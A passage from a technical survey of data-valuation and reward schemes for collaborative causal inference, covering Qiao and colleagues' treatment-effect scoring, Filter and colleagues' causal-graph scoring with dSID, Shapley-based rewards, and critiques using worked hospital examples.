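Both pairs of scores satisfy all four axioms, but A deserves the whole reward in one case and has made the result worse in the other. Scoring against the combined result always gives the scores in the column where X causes Y, because it assumes the combined answer is correct.

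## Scoring data by the treatment effect it yields

Qiao and colleagues also assume that the combined answer is correct, but they estimate a treatment effect instead of a graph, which is easier to score because it is a single number. A trusted coordinator holds every party's records, estimates the effect from each coalition's data, and scores the coalition by how close its estimate comes to the one from all the data. The coordinator rewards the parties with estimates instead of money, and a party with better data receives a more accurate estimate.

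### From records to an estimate

In a randomised trial, the estimated treatment effect is the average outcome of the treated patients minus that of the untreated patients. In ordinary hospital records this difference can be misleading, as it was in the stroke example. Qiao and colleagues therefore use potential outcome regression in their main experiments. The coordinator fits a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without the treatment from characteristics such as age, then averages the difference over all patients. This gives the correct effect of −3 points in the stroke example. Like the PC algorithm, the method assumes there are no hidden common causes.

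Every estimate has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Quadrupling the number of records halves it. With 30 or more records, the chance error roughly follows a normal distribution, so the scheme treats each coalition's result as a normal distribution centred on its estimate τ, with the standard error σ as its standard deviation.

### The value of an estimate

If S is a coalition and N is the grand coalition, the value of S is

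v(S) = −KL(S's distribution ‖ N's distribution) = ln(σ_S/σ_N) − [σ_S² + (τ_S − τ_N)²] / (2σ_N²) + ½

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the score for surprising data. The grand coalition has a value of 0, and every other result scores 0 or less. Suppose the pooled estimate is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5. The last column of the table shows what the value would be if the two distributions in the divergence changed places:

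| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Value | Value in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −2.81 | −0.82 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 | −0.81 | −0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 | −0.32 | −0.81 |
| 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.5 to 3.5 | −2.32 | −8.81 |

The direction determines whether a standard error is penalized more for being too large or too small. In the direction Qiao and colleagues chose, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the standard error when it is too large, but only slowly as it becomes too small. They argue that an overly wide interval is what stops a hospital from using an estimate.

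The last row shows the drawback. An estimate of 3.0 with a standard error of 0.25 scores higher than the same estimate with a standard error of 1.0, even though only the second has an interval that includes the pooled estimate. A hospital that worries most about acting on a precise but wrong estimate would want the opposite ranking. This matters less if small coalitions have larger standard errors than the whole group, as they usually do.

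Qiao and colleagues also considered simpler measures. The distance between the two estimates leaves out the standard error, so it would give the second and third rows the same score. Weighting by precision, as medical researchers do when they combine published trials, doesn't account for whether the estimate is right, so it would give the last two rows the same score. Information gain and volume measure how much the data help a predictor, but a good predictor may not give an accurate treatment effect.

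### Three hospitals and one pooled estimate

Suppose A and B each hold a quarter of the records and C holds half, all from the same population. Each coalition's estimate is then the average of its members' estimates, weighted by how many records each member holds.

| Coalition | Estimate | Standard error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.00 | −2.81 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.00 | −2.81 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
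| A and B | 2.0 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| A and C | 2.33 | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| B and C | 1.67 | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| A, B and C | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The Shapley formula also needs a value for the empty coalition, which has no estimate. Qiao and colleagues give it the value of the worst single party, here −2.81. The Shapley values are then 0.51 each for A and B and 1.79 for C. A and B have poor estimates, but they are valuable to each other because their errors cancel.

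When A joins C, the value falls from −0.15 to −0.25, even though the extra records make the estimate more precise. C's own estimate happened to equal the pooled one, and adding A's records moves the estimate away from it.

Qiao and colleagues' main theorem assumes that every marginal contribution is positive. They write that this assumption fails in less than 1% of cases, but in their appendix, which reports 1,000 runs on each of three datasets, 19% to 27% of the marginal contributions were zero or negative. The less than 1% figure matches the share of Shapley values that were zero or negative, which is lower because each Shapley value averages many marginal contributions.

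### Scaling the Shapley value into a reward

An estimate, like a model, can be copied, so the rewards need not add up to a fixed total. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* gives the usual reward for this case, the ρ-Shapley reward:

reward of i = v(N) · (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ

Here φᵢ is party i's Shapley value, φ* is the highest one, and ρ is above 0 and at most 1. In the earlier example, where three hospitals trained a predictor with a utility of 0.36, the Shapley values were 0.11 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.14 for C. With ρ = 1, C gets the full model, with an AUROC of 0.86, and A and B get models with an AUROC of 0.78. With ρ = 0.5, A and B get 0.82. As ρ approaches 0, everyone gets the same model.

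This formula does not work for treatment effects, because the pooled estimate has a value of 0 and so every reward would be 0. Qiao and colleagues shift the scale by the worst party's value, v∅, and add a floor:

rᵢ = v∅ + max{ vᵢ − v∅, −v∅ · (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ }

The first term in the brackets guarantees that a party never gets less than the value vᵢ of its own estimate. The second raises the reward from v∅ towards 0 as the party's Shapley value rises. The formula should meet these conditions:

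- No reward is below the worst party's own value or above 0.
- At least one party gets the pooled estimate.
- No party gets an estimate worth less than its own. This is individual rationality.
- Useless data earn the lowest possible reward, equal contributions earn equal rewards, and a party earns strictly more if it contributes more to some coalition and no less to any other. A party that improves its data also earns more.
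- The sum of the rewards is as large as the other conditions allow.

Suppose the worst party's value is −8, party i's own value is −5, and its Shapley value is a quarter of the highest. With ρ = 0.5, the second term is 8 × 0.5 = 4, which is more than the floor of 3, so the reward is −4. With ρ = 1, the second term is only 2, so the floor applies and the reward is −5. The party then gains nothing by joining, and a slightly larger contribution would not change its reward. To prevent this, ρ must satisfy

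ρ ≤ ln(1 − vᵢ/v∅) / ln(φᵢ/φ*)

for every party. For party i, the limit is ln(0.375)/ln(0.25), or about 0.71.

A single party can push this limit on ρ close to zero. If party i's own value were −0.1 instead of −5, ρ could be at most 0.009. A party with a tenth of the highest Shapley value would then get −0.16, almost the same as the best party. The fairness conditions would still hold, because they require a larger contribution to earn more but don't specify how much more.

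Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, object that the scaled reward can let one party gain more from another than it gives back, which violates a condition they call balanced reciprocity. Suppose three parties are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, and any coalition is worth the sum of its members. If the first two work together with ρ = 1, their rewards are 1.5 and 3, so the first gains 0.5 and the second gains 1. A ρ of about 0.58 makes these gains equal, but if the first party works with the third at the same ρ, the first gains 1.10 and the third gains 1.

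Their replacement gives one party the full value and sets the other rewards so that every two parties gain equally from each other's presence. With all three parties, the rewards are 3, 5 and 6, compared with 2, 4 and 6 under the scaled Shapley value with ρ = 1. It is the only rule that equalizes these gains, gives some party the full value and leaves outsiders with what they have alone. However, a party's reward can fall when another joins, as in their four-party example, where one party's reward drops from 7 to 5. The rule also guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than alone only if extra data never lower a coalition's value, which can fail for treatment effects, as it did with A and C.

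### Paying with noisy estimates

A reward of −4 is only a number, and the coordinator has to turn it into an estimate that a hospital can use. It could give everyone the pooled estimate and widen the standard error for parties with low rewards, but they could ignore the standard error and trust the estimate. Moving each party's own estimate part of the way towards the pooled one would also give too much away, because the party could see the direction and go further. The coordinator therefore adds random noise:

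1. It draws an estimate from a normal distribution centred on the pooled estimate. The spread is 2σ_N · √(rᵢ/v∅), so a party with a higher reward gets less noise.
2. It draws again if the estimate has the wrong sign, or if it is so far off that no standard error would give it the value rᵢ.
3. It calculates the standard error that gives the result a value of exactly rᵢ. If two would do, it uses the larger.

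Suppose again that the pooled estimate is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, the worst party's value is −8 and the reward is −4. The spread is 0.71, and the estimate must be between 0.59 and 3.41. Three possible results are:

| Estimate drawn | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.69 | −1.3 to 5.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.57 | −0.5 to 5.7 |
| 3.2 | 1.10 | 1.1 to 5.3 |

The scheme preserves the sign of the treatment effect so that no clinic concludes from its reward that a helpful drug is harmful, but it does not preserve statistical significance. In this example, the pooled interval, 1.0 to 3.0, shows that the drug works. Yet about nine in ten draws would give the hospital an interval that includes zero, which most doctors would read as no proof of an effect.

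The table also shows a leak that Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. For a given reward, an estimate closer to the pooled one has a larger standard error. A hospital that knew its reward value and the pooled standard error could calculate exactly how far its estimate was from the pooled one, leaving only two possible values for the pooled estimate. Hospitals could also average their rewards to cancel much of the noise.

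If the true effect is close to zero, keeping the sign biases the rewards. With a pooled estimate of 0.1 and the same noise, the coordinator would reject almost half of the draws as negative, and the rest would average about 0.55. Qiao and colleagues simulated this case and also found that the rewards consistently overstated the effect. They argue that parties with poor data would overestimate it even more if they worked alone.

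Withholding the best estimate of a drug's effect from a hospital affects its patients too. In a summary for AI Singapore, Qiao and colleagues agree that it would be better to give everyone the best estimate, if that were possible. They defend the scheme by arguing that parties with good data might otherwise refuse to take part, and then the best estimate would not exist. Their simulations cannot show whether hospitals would refuse.

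### What the experiments found

Qiao and colleagues tested the scheme on three datasets:

- **TCGA:** 9,659 cancer patients, of whom 4,130 were in the treated group. The outcome is recovery, and the models use the activity of 50 randomly chosen genes.
- **JOBS:** 722 people from a US job-training experiment, 297 of whom received the training. The outcome is later earnings.
- **IHDP:** 747 premature infants, 139 of whom received specialist child care. The outcome is a simulated cognitive test score, so the true effect is known.

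The experiments used 1,000 random splits of each dataset into five equal parts, one per party. The gain is the average difference between a party's reward and the value of its own estimate. The cost is the average difference between the pooled estimate's value and the reward.

| | TCGA | JOBS | IHDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 73.3 | 81.5 | 164.9 |
| Average cost | 14.4 | 13.0 | 52.6 |
| Smallest gain | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
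| Smallest cost | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The gain and the shortfall from free sharing add up to the average distance between a party's own value and 0, so the scheme gave parties 76% to 86% of what they would have gained from free sharing. The rewards followed the Shapley values rather than the quality of the parties' own estimates. On IHDP, one party earned a higher reward than another despite having a worse estimate, because its data improved the other parties' estimates more. Results were similar with two other ways of estimating the effect and with decision trees in place of linear models.

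The gains are surprisingly large. If five parties hold equal random parts of one population, the formula gives an average own value of about −3.2, because a party's estimate is typically two pooled standard errors from the pooled one. The experiments gave averages between −88 and −218, which imply a typical distance of 13 to 21 standard errors. On IHDP, a fifth of the data contains about 28 treated infants, too few for a stable linear model with 25 characteristics. JOBS has only eight characteristics, so this explanation does not fit it, and the standard errors there are probably too small. At such distances, the value is almost a plain squared distance, the measure that Qiao and colleagues rejected because it ignores the standard error.

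In the original units, the pooled estimate missed the true effect on IHDP by 0.05, while the parties' own estimates missed by 1.62 on average. On JOBS, the errors were 82.5 and 811 dollars. Pooling reduced the error on both datasets, though the "true" effect on JOBS must itself be an estimate.

### How much depends on the reference

Every score depends on the pooled estimate, so Qiao and colleagues shifted it by up to 20% in either direction and recalculated the values for one IHDP party. Its own value ranged from near 0 to about −160, and its Shapley value from about 70 to 130. They describe the method as quite sensitive to the reference. The Shapley value changes in a straight line as the reference moves, at a rate of

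(average change in a coalition's estimate when the party joins) / σ_N²

where the average uses the Shapley weights. A party whose data push estimates upwards therefore gains whenever the reference is too high.

In the three-hospital example, if the reference is 2.4 instead of 2.0, A's own value rises from −2.81 to −1.53 and B's falls from −2.81 to −4.73, although the two hospitals have the same number of records. With a standard error of 0.5, the pooled estimate would miss the truth by 0.4 or more about four times in ten by chance alone. On IHDP, a 20% shift was much larger than the pooled estimate's actual error, so the test was harsher there than it would be for a small network with a wide pooled interval.

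Qiao and colleagues also compared the parties' rankings under the pooled reference with their rankings under the true effect. Kendall's correlation is 1 when two rankings put every pair of parties in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. It was 0.78 on IHDP and 0.74 on JOBS for the parties' own values, and 0.70 and 0.55 for the rewards. A correlation of 0.55 means that about 22% of pairs were in the wrong order. This may be good enough to spot very poor data, but two hospitals with similar scores could reasonably dispute which should get the better estimate.

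The reference can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. Suppose no hospital in the stroke example records age, and the pooled estimate is that the drug raises the risk by 5.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. A small trial that finds the true effect of −3 points, with a standard error of 1.0, would have a value of about −142. A hospital that repeated the others' mistake, also with a standard error of 1.0, would have a value of −0.81, so the scheme would score the only correct result as by far the worst.

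### Parties who copy their records

Qiao and colleagues assume that hospitals will not submit false data, because they share the goal of helping patients. When the researchers added heavy random noise to one party's data in a test on IHDP, the parties' rewards fell by 30.9 on average, about a fifth of the usual gain. The noisy party's reward fell by 23.6, but the standard error was 17.3, so that drop could be due to chance.

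Duplicating records is also a more effective way to cheat than using random noise. Suppose hospital A enters each of its records four times. Its estimate stays at 3.0, but its standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the pooled estimate moves from 2.0 to 2.43. A's Shapley value rises from 0.51 to 5.09, above C's 4.00 and B's 0.08. As the top-scoring party, A receives the exact pooled estimate and its standard error, so it can subtract its own copies and recover the undistorted estimate, 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5. B and C get noisy versions of the distorted estimate.

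The scheme for honest data by Sim and colleagues does not apply directly to treatment effects, because it tests each coalition's model on secret validation records, and no single record contains a treatment effect. A secret randomised trial could replace those records, but a coordinator who had a large one would have little need for the hospitals' data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) describes a way to reward parties for honesty and for contributing more data, and one version works without a known prior. The coordinator has to choose which features of the data to compare, and no choice is best for every problem. The paper covers data sharing in general and does not address treatment effects.

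### Hospitals with different patients

Each party's patients may be unrepresentative, but the scheme assumes that the combined records represent the population every party cares about. Suppose 80% of one hospital's patients are old and 80% of another's are young. In the stroke example, the drug helps old patients more, so it changes the risk by −4.2 points at the first hospital and −1.8 at the second. If the hospitals are the same size, the pooled estimate is −3. A hospital that measured the effect on its own patients perfectly would still score badly, and the reward would move its estimate away from the figure its doctors need.

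Newer methods can estimate treatment effects when populations differ. *Efficient collaborative learning of the average treatment effect* (Li and Duan, 2024) lets the user choose the target population and combines that population's individual records with summary statistics from other sites, without repeated rounds of communication. Li and Duan used the method to estimate the effect of insulin on heart failure in patients with type 2 diabetes. In *Collaborative Heterogeneous Causal Inference Beyond Meta-Analysis* (Guo et al., 2024), the sites jointly model which patients receive the treatment. Guo et al. report that this improves more on combining separate site estimates when the sites differ more.

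These methods produce estimates, not scores. If each hospital chose its own target population, each would have its own reference, and the same records could be valuable to one hospital and useless to another. Qiao and colleagues say their scheme would then need new definitions of valuable data and of a party's contribution, and different rewards.

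## Scoring data by the causal graph it yields

Parties estimating a single treatment effect must agree on the treatment, the outcome and the variables to adjust for. The 2024 scheme by Filter and colleagues removes this requirement. A trusted coordinator runs the PC algorithm on each coalition's records to get a CPDAG, a graph that shows the causal directions the data determine and leaves the other edges undirected. The coordinator then estimates the effect of every variable on every other. A coalition scores well if its CPDAG and its estimated effects are both close to those from all the parties' data. Filter and colleagues designed the scheme for uses such as genetic research, where data are expensive and one institution's patients may be unrepresentative. They assume that every party cares equally about every effect, which they call a "rather strict assumption".

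### Wrong edges and wrong predictions

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables whose connection differs between two graphs, whether an edge is missing, extra or reversed. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a guide to causal discovery in time series, calls it the most widely used metric.

SHD gives all errors the same weight. If an estimate of the stroke graph reverses the arrow from age to the drug and gets the other two arrows right, its SHD is only 1. But a hospital that relied on it would not adjust for age and would conclude that the drug raises the risk of stroke by 5.4 points.

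Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong predictions about interventions instead. For each ordered pair of variables, such as the effect of the drug on stroke, the SID compares the estimated graph with the true one:

- If the estimated graph has an arrow from the second variable to the first, it implies that the first has no effect on the second. This is wrong if the first does affect the second, directly or through other variables.
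- Otherwise, the prediction comes from comparing records in which the first variable's direct causes, according to the estimated graph, have the same values. This is wrong if adjusting for those variables does not give the correct effect in the true graph, for example because they leave out a common cause.

The reversed arrow in the stroke graph makes four of the six predictions wrong: the drug's effects on stroke and age, and age's effects on the drug and stroke. The other two predictions, that stroke affects neither the drug nor age, are right.

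In Peters and Bühlmann's five-variable example, adding one arrow causes no wrong predictions and reversing one makes 8 of the 20 predictions wrong, though the structural Hamming distance (SHD) is 1 in both cases. Extra arrows don't increase the structural intervention distance (SID) because adjusting for an unnecessary variable still gives the right answer with enough data. A graph that connects every pair of variables can therefore have a SID of 0.

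### From one graph to a whole class

The graphs in a CPDAG's equivalence class may lead to different predictions, so Peters and Bühlmann report the lowest and highest SID in the class. If the true graph is a chain of p variables, this range is as wide as possible, because the class includes both the true chain, with a SID of 0, and the reversed chain, whose p(p − 1) predictions are all wrong.

In their simulations with five variables and 100 records, the PC algorithm's average SID ranged from 4.3 for the best graph in the class to 7.7 for the worst. A random graph, generated without using the data, averaged 6.1 and beat the worst graph in the PC algorithm's class in 77 of 100 runs. By SHD, a random graph beat the PC algorithm in only 8 runs. The algorithm finds connections more reliably than directions, so a small hospital will tend to look worse under a score based on interventions.

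The Shapley formula needs one number for each coalition, not a range. Filter and colleagues therefore define the distribution SID, or dSID, which works as follows for each ordered pair:

1. List all the graphs that the coalition's CPDAG stands for, and give each the same weight.
2. Group the graphs that lead to the same effect. If X — Y is the only edge, half of the graphs give X an effect on Y and the other half give it none.
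3. Do the same for the CPDAG from the pooled data.
4. Count the pair as correct only if every group in the coalition's CPDAG has a match in the pooled one, with the same effect and the same share of the graphs.

The equal weights are a convention. In the class X — Y — Z, two of the three graphs have an arrow from Y to X, so equal weighting makes that direction twice as likely as the reverse, although the data do not distinguish between them.

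### A party that finds both edges and gets the lowest score

Suppose the pooled data give the collider X → Y ← Z, and one party's data give the undirected chain X — Y — Z. The party's CPDAG represents the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z. In the table, "slope" means the effect estimated by regressing the second variable on the first.

| Effect | Pooled graph | Party's three graphs |
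|---|---|---|
| X on Y | slope | slope in one, 0 in two |
| Z on Y | slope | slope in one, 0 in two |
| Y on X | 0 | slope in two, 0 in one |
| Y on Z | 0 | slope in two, 0 in one |
| X on Z | 0 | slope in one, 0 in two |
| Z on X | 0 | slope in one, 0 in two |

The pooled graph gives one definite answer for every pair, but the party's CPDAG never does, so all six pairs count as wrong. The graph score, −dSID/(p(p − 1)), is then −6/6 = −1, the lowest possible, although the party found both edges and no false ones.

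Other graphs the party might have found compare with the pooled collider as follows:

| Party's graph | SHD | SID | dSID | Graph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y ← Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No edges | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.33 |
| X — Y only | 2 | 1 to 4 | 3 or 4 | −0.50 or −0.67 |
| X — Y — Z | 2 | 3 to 6 | 6 | −1 |
| All three edges, undirected | 3 | 0 to 5 | 6 | −1 |

A hospital whose records show no connections scores higher than one that found both connections. Without any edges, the scheme adjusts for nothing, which happens to be correct for the effects of X and Z. For each pair, one of the three graphs from the hospital with the chain is right, but the hospital gets no credit for it. The three graphs make 3, 3 and 6 wrong predictions. If the coordinator averaged these, the hospital would have 4 errors and a score of −0.67, which would be fairer but still lower than the score for finding nothing.

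The score for X — Y alone depends on an arbitrary choice between the two graphs in that class. Both imply that X has no effect on Z, so the algorithm groups them and uses either one for the comparison. If it uses X → Y, it adjusts for nothing, and the pair counts as correct. If it uses Y → X, it adjusts for Y. In the pooled graph, Y is a common effect of X and Z, so adjusting for it creates a false association, and the pair counts as wrong. Filter and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about Markov equivalent graphs, but the party's graph and the pooled graph are usually not equivalent.

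The printed algorithm also needs a rule that sets a variable's effect on its direct causes to zero. The paper uses this rule elsewhere, and so does the table above. Without it, comparing the collider with itself gives a dSID of 2, even though the graphs are identical. This happens because the algorithm checks whether X and Z, the direct causes of Y, are a valid set to adjust for when estimating Y's effect on X, and a set that includes X is not valid.

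### Adding the size of the effects

Two parties can find the same graph and still estimate effects of different sizes. For the pairs on which the graphs agree, Filter and colleagues therefore add the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coalition's estimate and the pooled one, in the direction that Qiao and colleagues use for a single treatment effect. The value of coalition S is

v(S) = −dSID/(p(p − 1)) − (average divergence over the pairs that agree)

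If the graphs do not determine a direction, the divergence compares two mixtures, such as one third "slope" and two thirds "zero". The pooled estimate has a value of 0.

Filter and colleagues expect the second term to be much smaller than the first, because parties whose graphs agree should have similar data. But the divergence has no upper limit and is large even under ideal conditions. Suppose five hospitals hold equal random shares of the records and all find the correct collider. For each effect a hospital estimates, the average divergence from the pooled result is about 3.2, as it was for treatment effects. Each hospital estimates four of the six effects and the other two are fixed at zero, so its value is about −(4/6) × 3.2 = −2.1.

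The hospital with the undirected chain has no agreeing pairs, so its second term is zero divided by zero. The paper gives no rule for this case. If the coordinator sets the term to zero, the hospital's value is −1, well above the −2.1 of a hospital with the correct graph. A hospital would need about a third of all the records before its correct graph could be expected to score higher than the wrong one.

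One fix is to give each pair a penalty between 0 and 1: 1 if the graphs disagree, and 1 − e^(−divergence) if they agree. The value would be minus the average penalty over all pairs. The hospital with the chain would still get −1, and the five hospitals with the correct graph would average −0.64 or higher. A pair on which the graphs agree could then never get a larger penalty than one on which they disagree.

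### How long a party keeps collecting

The scheme also aims to make parties collect more data. Each party collects a fixed number of records per step, at a fixed cost. A party working alone has no benchmark, so Filter and colleagues assume that it compares its earlier estimates with its latest one. Its improvement rate at step t is

rate(t) = (1/(t − 1)) · Σ [v(estimate t) − v(estimate s)] / (t − s)

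where the sum runs over the earlier steps s. The party stops when this rate falls below the cost of a step.

Suppose a step costs 0.10. At step 3, the party's first two estimates have values of −0.6 and −0.2 when scored against its third. The rate is (0.6/2 + 0.2/1)/2 = 0.25, which is above the cost, so the party continues. At step 4, the three earlier estimates have values of −0.5, −0.1 and −0.05 when scored against the new one. The rate falls to 0.09, which is below the cost, so the party stops.

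This rate measures any change in the graph, whether or not it is an improvement. A party gets a graph contribution of 1 whether its graph goes from the chain to the collider or from the collider to the chain. A party can also stop collecting data too early. In the earlier example of two hospitals with 1,500 records each, a weak connection usually appeared only when they combined their records. A hospital that collects in small steps may see its graph stay the same for several steps and stop just before it would have found the connection.

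The rate always lies between 0 and 1 for the graph score but not for the full value, although Filter and colleagues state that it always does. For example, if a party's first estimate has a full value of −2.1 against its second, its rate at step 2 is 2.1.

### The data-maximizing mechanism

Their first mechanism applies accuracy shaping, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, to causal graphs. It has three stages:

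- Until the step at which the party would have stopped alone, it gets its own estimate.
- After that, it gets an estimate just good enough to keep its improvement rate slightly above its cost.
- When even the pooled estimate would not be enough, it gets the pooled estimate.

From the second stage on, the server measures all values against the pooled estimate.

Suppose the party in the example would stop at step 4 on its own, and its first three estimates have values of −0.9, −0.7 and −0.6 against the pooled one. At step 4, the server gives it an estimate with a value of −0.52, which makes its rate exactly 0.10. The value is −0.42 at step 5 and rises by about 0.10 per step until it reaches −0.02 at step 9. At step 10, even the pooled estimate gives a rate of only 0.08, so the party takes it and stops, having collected data for ten steps instead of four. This assumes that the pooled estimate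 does not change.

The paper does not explain how to build an estimate with a chosen value. With three variables, the graph score can only be a multiple of one sixth, so the server would have to give the hospital a graph with about three wrong predictions and then adjust the effects. Qiao and colleagues keep the sign of the treatment effect correct when they add noise to a reward, but Filter and colleagues set no such limit. A deliberately wrong graph could lead a hospital to adjust for the wrong variables in every later study.

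### The fair mechanism

The second mechanism gives better estimates to parties with better data. The improvement rate must equal the party's cost plus a reward, rather than just cover the cost. The reward is a scaled Shapley value, like the one Qiao and colleagues use. It ranges from 0 for a party that adds nothing to −v∅ for the party with the highest Shapley value, where v∅ is the worst party's own value.

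The reward is a level, while the improvement rate is an amount per step, and this weakens the mechanism. Suppose v∅ is −1, a step costs 0.05, and three parties have rewards of 1, 0.25 and 0. Their target rates are 1.05, 0.30 and 0.05. If all of a party's earlier estimates were as bad as −1, the highest rate the server could offer at step t would be

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 1)) / (t − 1)

This is 1 at step 2, 0.52 at step 5 and 0.29 at step 11. The first party's target is out of reach from the start, so it gets the pooled estimate as soon as the first stage ends. The second gets it by step 11 at the latest, and the third by about step 106 if it is still collecting. The main reward for better data is therefore getting the same estimate sooner. But a party with better data also loses its incentive to keep collecting sooner. Filter and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism no longer maximizes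 the amount of data.

### Does the proof hold?

Filter and colleagues prove that no other mechanism can collect more data than their first one without giving some party a worse estimate than its own. The proof sets the value of the pooled estimate at 1, but by definition it is 0. This error is harmless because the step that uses the value only requires that no estimate has a higher value than the pooled one, which is still true at 0 since both terms of the value are zero or negative.

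Two inequalities in the proof point the wrong way, but reversing them gives a sound argument for a fixed benchmark. The paper's mechanism gives a party the worst estimates that will keep it collecting data, so any rival mechanism that keeps it collecting must give estimates at least as good. Better estimates leave the party less to gain from the pooled one, so the rival cannot keep it collecting once the paper's mechanism has failed to.

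The argument for the theorem holds only if the pooled estimate has stopped changing, and it will keep changing while parties are still adding data. An estimate close to the pooled graph at step 3 may be far from the one at step 8. A rival mechanism whose early estimates are far from the later graph would give the party a higher improvement rate and could keep it collecting data for longer.

The mechanisms also require parties to be honest and the server to know every party's costs, both of which Filter and colleagues list as limitations. They published the code, but their paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence of how often these problems would change a payment.

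### Who sets the reference

A party with most of the records largely determines the graph it is judged by. Suppose hospital A holds 90% of the records and hospitals B and C hold 5% each, all from the same population. For each estimated effect, A's average divergence from the pooled result is about 0.06, while B's and C's are each about 17.5. Part of this gap is justified, because more records give a more precise estimate. But if A's patients are unusual, the pooled result is unusual too. If A finds a slope of 0.2 and both B and C find 0.6, the pooled slope is about 0.24, so B and C look wrong even though they agree with each other.

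Copied records can also create false edges. Entering every record four times doubles the PC algorithm's test statistic, which raises the chance of a false edge between two unrelated variables from 1% to about 20%. The copies also pull the reference towards the copier's graph.

In the worst case, comparing two CPDAGs with p variables takes on the order of 2^(2p) steps, or about a trillion for 20 variables. The algorithm is much faster when graphs are sparse and mostly directed, as Filter and colleagues expect real graphs to be. But to calculate Shapley values, the coordinator still has to learn and compare a graph for every coalition, and small coalitions' graphs are the most likely to have many undirected edges.

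### Newer ways to compare graphs

*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) gives a faster way to compare CPDAGs. It counts how many causal effects someone would get wrong by using one graph when the other is true. If the graph being used does not determine an effect, this counts as correct only if the true graph does not determine it either. The result is a single number, computed without listing the graphs in each class, in time that grows at most with the fourth power of the number of variables.

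The method cannot distinguish between two CPDAGs if neither identifies any causal effect. *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (Wahl and Runge, 2024) gives the example of two undirected chains that share no edge but have a distance of zero. Henckel and colleagues defend this result because someone using either graph would rightly conclude that the data identify no effect. The dSID does distinguish such graphs. For the chains 1 — 2 — 3 — 4 and 2 — 4 — 1 — 3, variable 1 affects variable 2 in a quarter of the graphs in the first class and in half of those in the second.

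Wahl and Runge compare the independences that the two graphs imply. Their s/c-metric measures how often the graphs differ on whether two variables are independent when a set of other variables is held constant, across every pair and every such set. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they also offer faster versions that check one set for each pair. This approach suits observational data because the PC algorithm tests independences.

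Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025), in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*, measure the distance between two CPDAGs as the smallest number of steps from one to the other, where each step expands or shrinks the set of distributions the graph allows as little as possible. Their examples show that SHD can be misleading for CPDAGs. Removing a single edge from one graph changed the direction marks on many others, so the SHD was more than ten, although the new graph was only one step away. Another graph, two steps away, had an SHD of only 2 but fitted simulated data worse. Their program can compute exact distances for up to 13 variables.

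For the pooled collider, the measures compare the party that found both edges with one that found none as follows:

| Distance from X → Y ← Z | X — Y — Z | No edges | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSID | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Henckel and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Wahl and Runge's s/c-metric | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Taeb and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Replacing the dSID with the method of Henckel and colleagues would save computing time without changing the ranking. The s/c-metric reverses the ranking and gives the better score to the hospital that found both edges. Parties that want to use the graph immediately to predict treatment effects may prefer the first ranking. But if they are paying for the information in each hospital's records, the second is fairer, since no hospital could have determined the directions in a chain from observational records.

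A CPDAG assumes that the records include every common cause. Wahl and Runge, and Taeb and colleagues, also define their distances for graphs that allow hidden causes. Li and Kilbertus (2025), in *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents*, compare such graphs by the effects they imply. For each pair of variables, they list the formulas that would give the correct effect according to each graph and measure how much the lists overlap. This would suit hospitals that do not all record age, but the number of formulas grows quickly with the size of the graph.

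Researchers increasingly use more than one measure. *NOTREKS* (2026) reports both the SHD and a version of Henckel and colleagues' distance for each CPDAG. *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (Velev and Lessmann, 2024) combines six measures, including measures of wrong edges and wrong predictions about interventions, into one score. A combined score would provide the single number that the Shapley formula needs, but the parties would first have to agree on the weights.

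Distances can also show how uncertain the pooled graph is. Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, repeat the PC algorithm many times with random noise added to its tests, then find the smallest distance from the original graph that covers all the results. In simulations with ten variables, the single graph from the PC algorithm often differed from the true CPDAG, while the region within that distance usually contained it. A coordinator could give the same graph score to every coalition whose graph falls inside this region, so that payments would not depend on differences the pooled data cannot resolve.

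## When the pooled data give the wrong graph

Scoring each coalition against the graph learned from all the parties' data makes sense only if that graph is the best available approximation of the true one. It may not be, even when every hospital has good records and has learned the right graph from them.

Suppose two hospitals of equal size record their patients' red blood cell count, X, and breathing rate, Z. Within each hospital, X and Z are independent and each has a variance of 1. One hospital is in the mountains, where thin air raises both, so the averages of X and Z are (2, 2) there and (0, 0) at the other hospital. In the combined records, X and Z each have a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within the hospitals and 1 from the gap between them. Their covariance is 1, all of it from the gap, so their correlation is 1/2.

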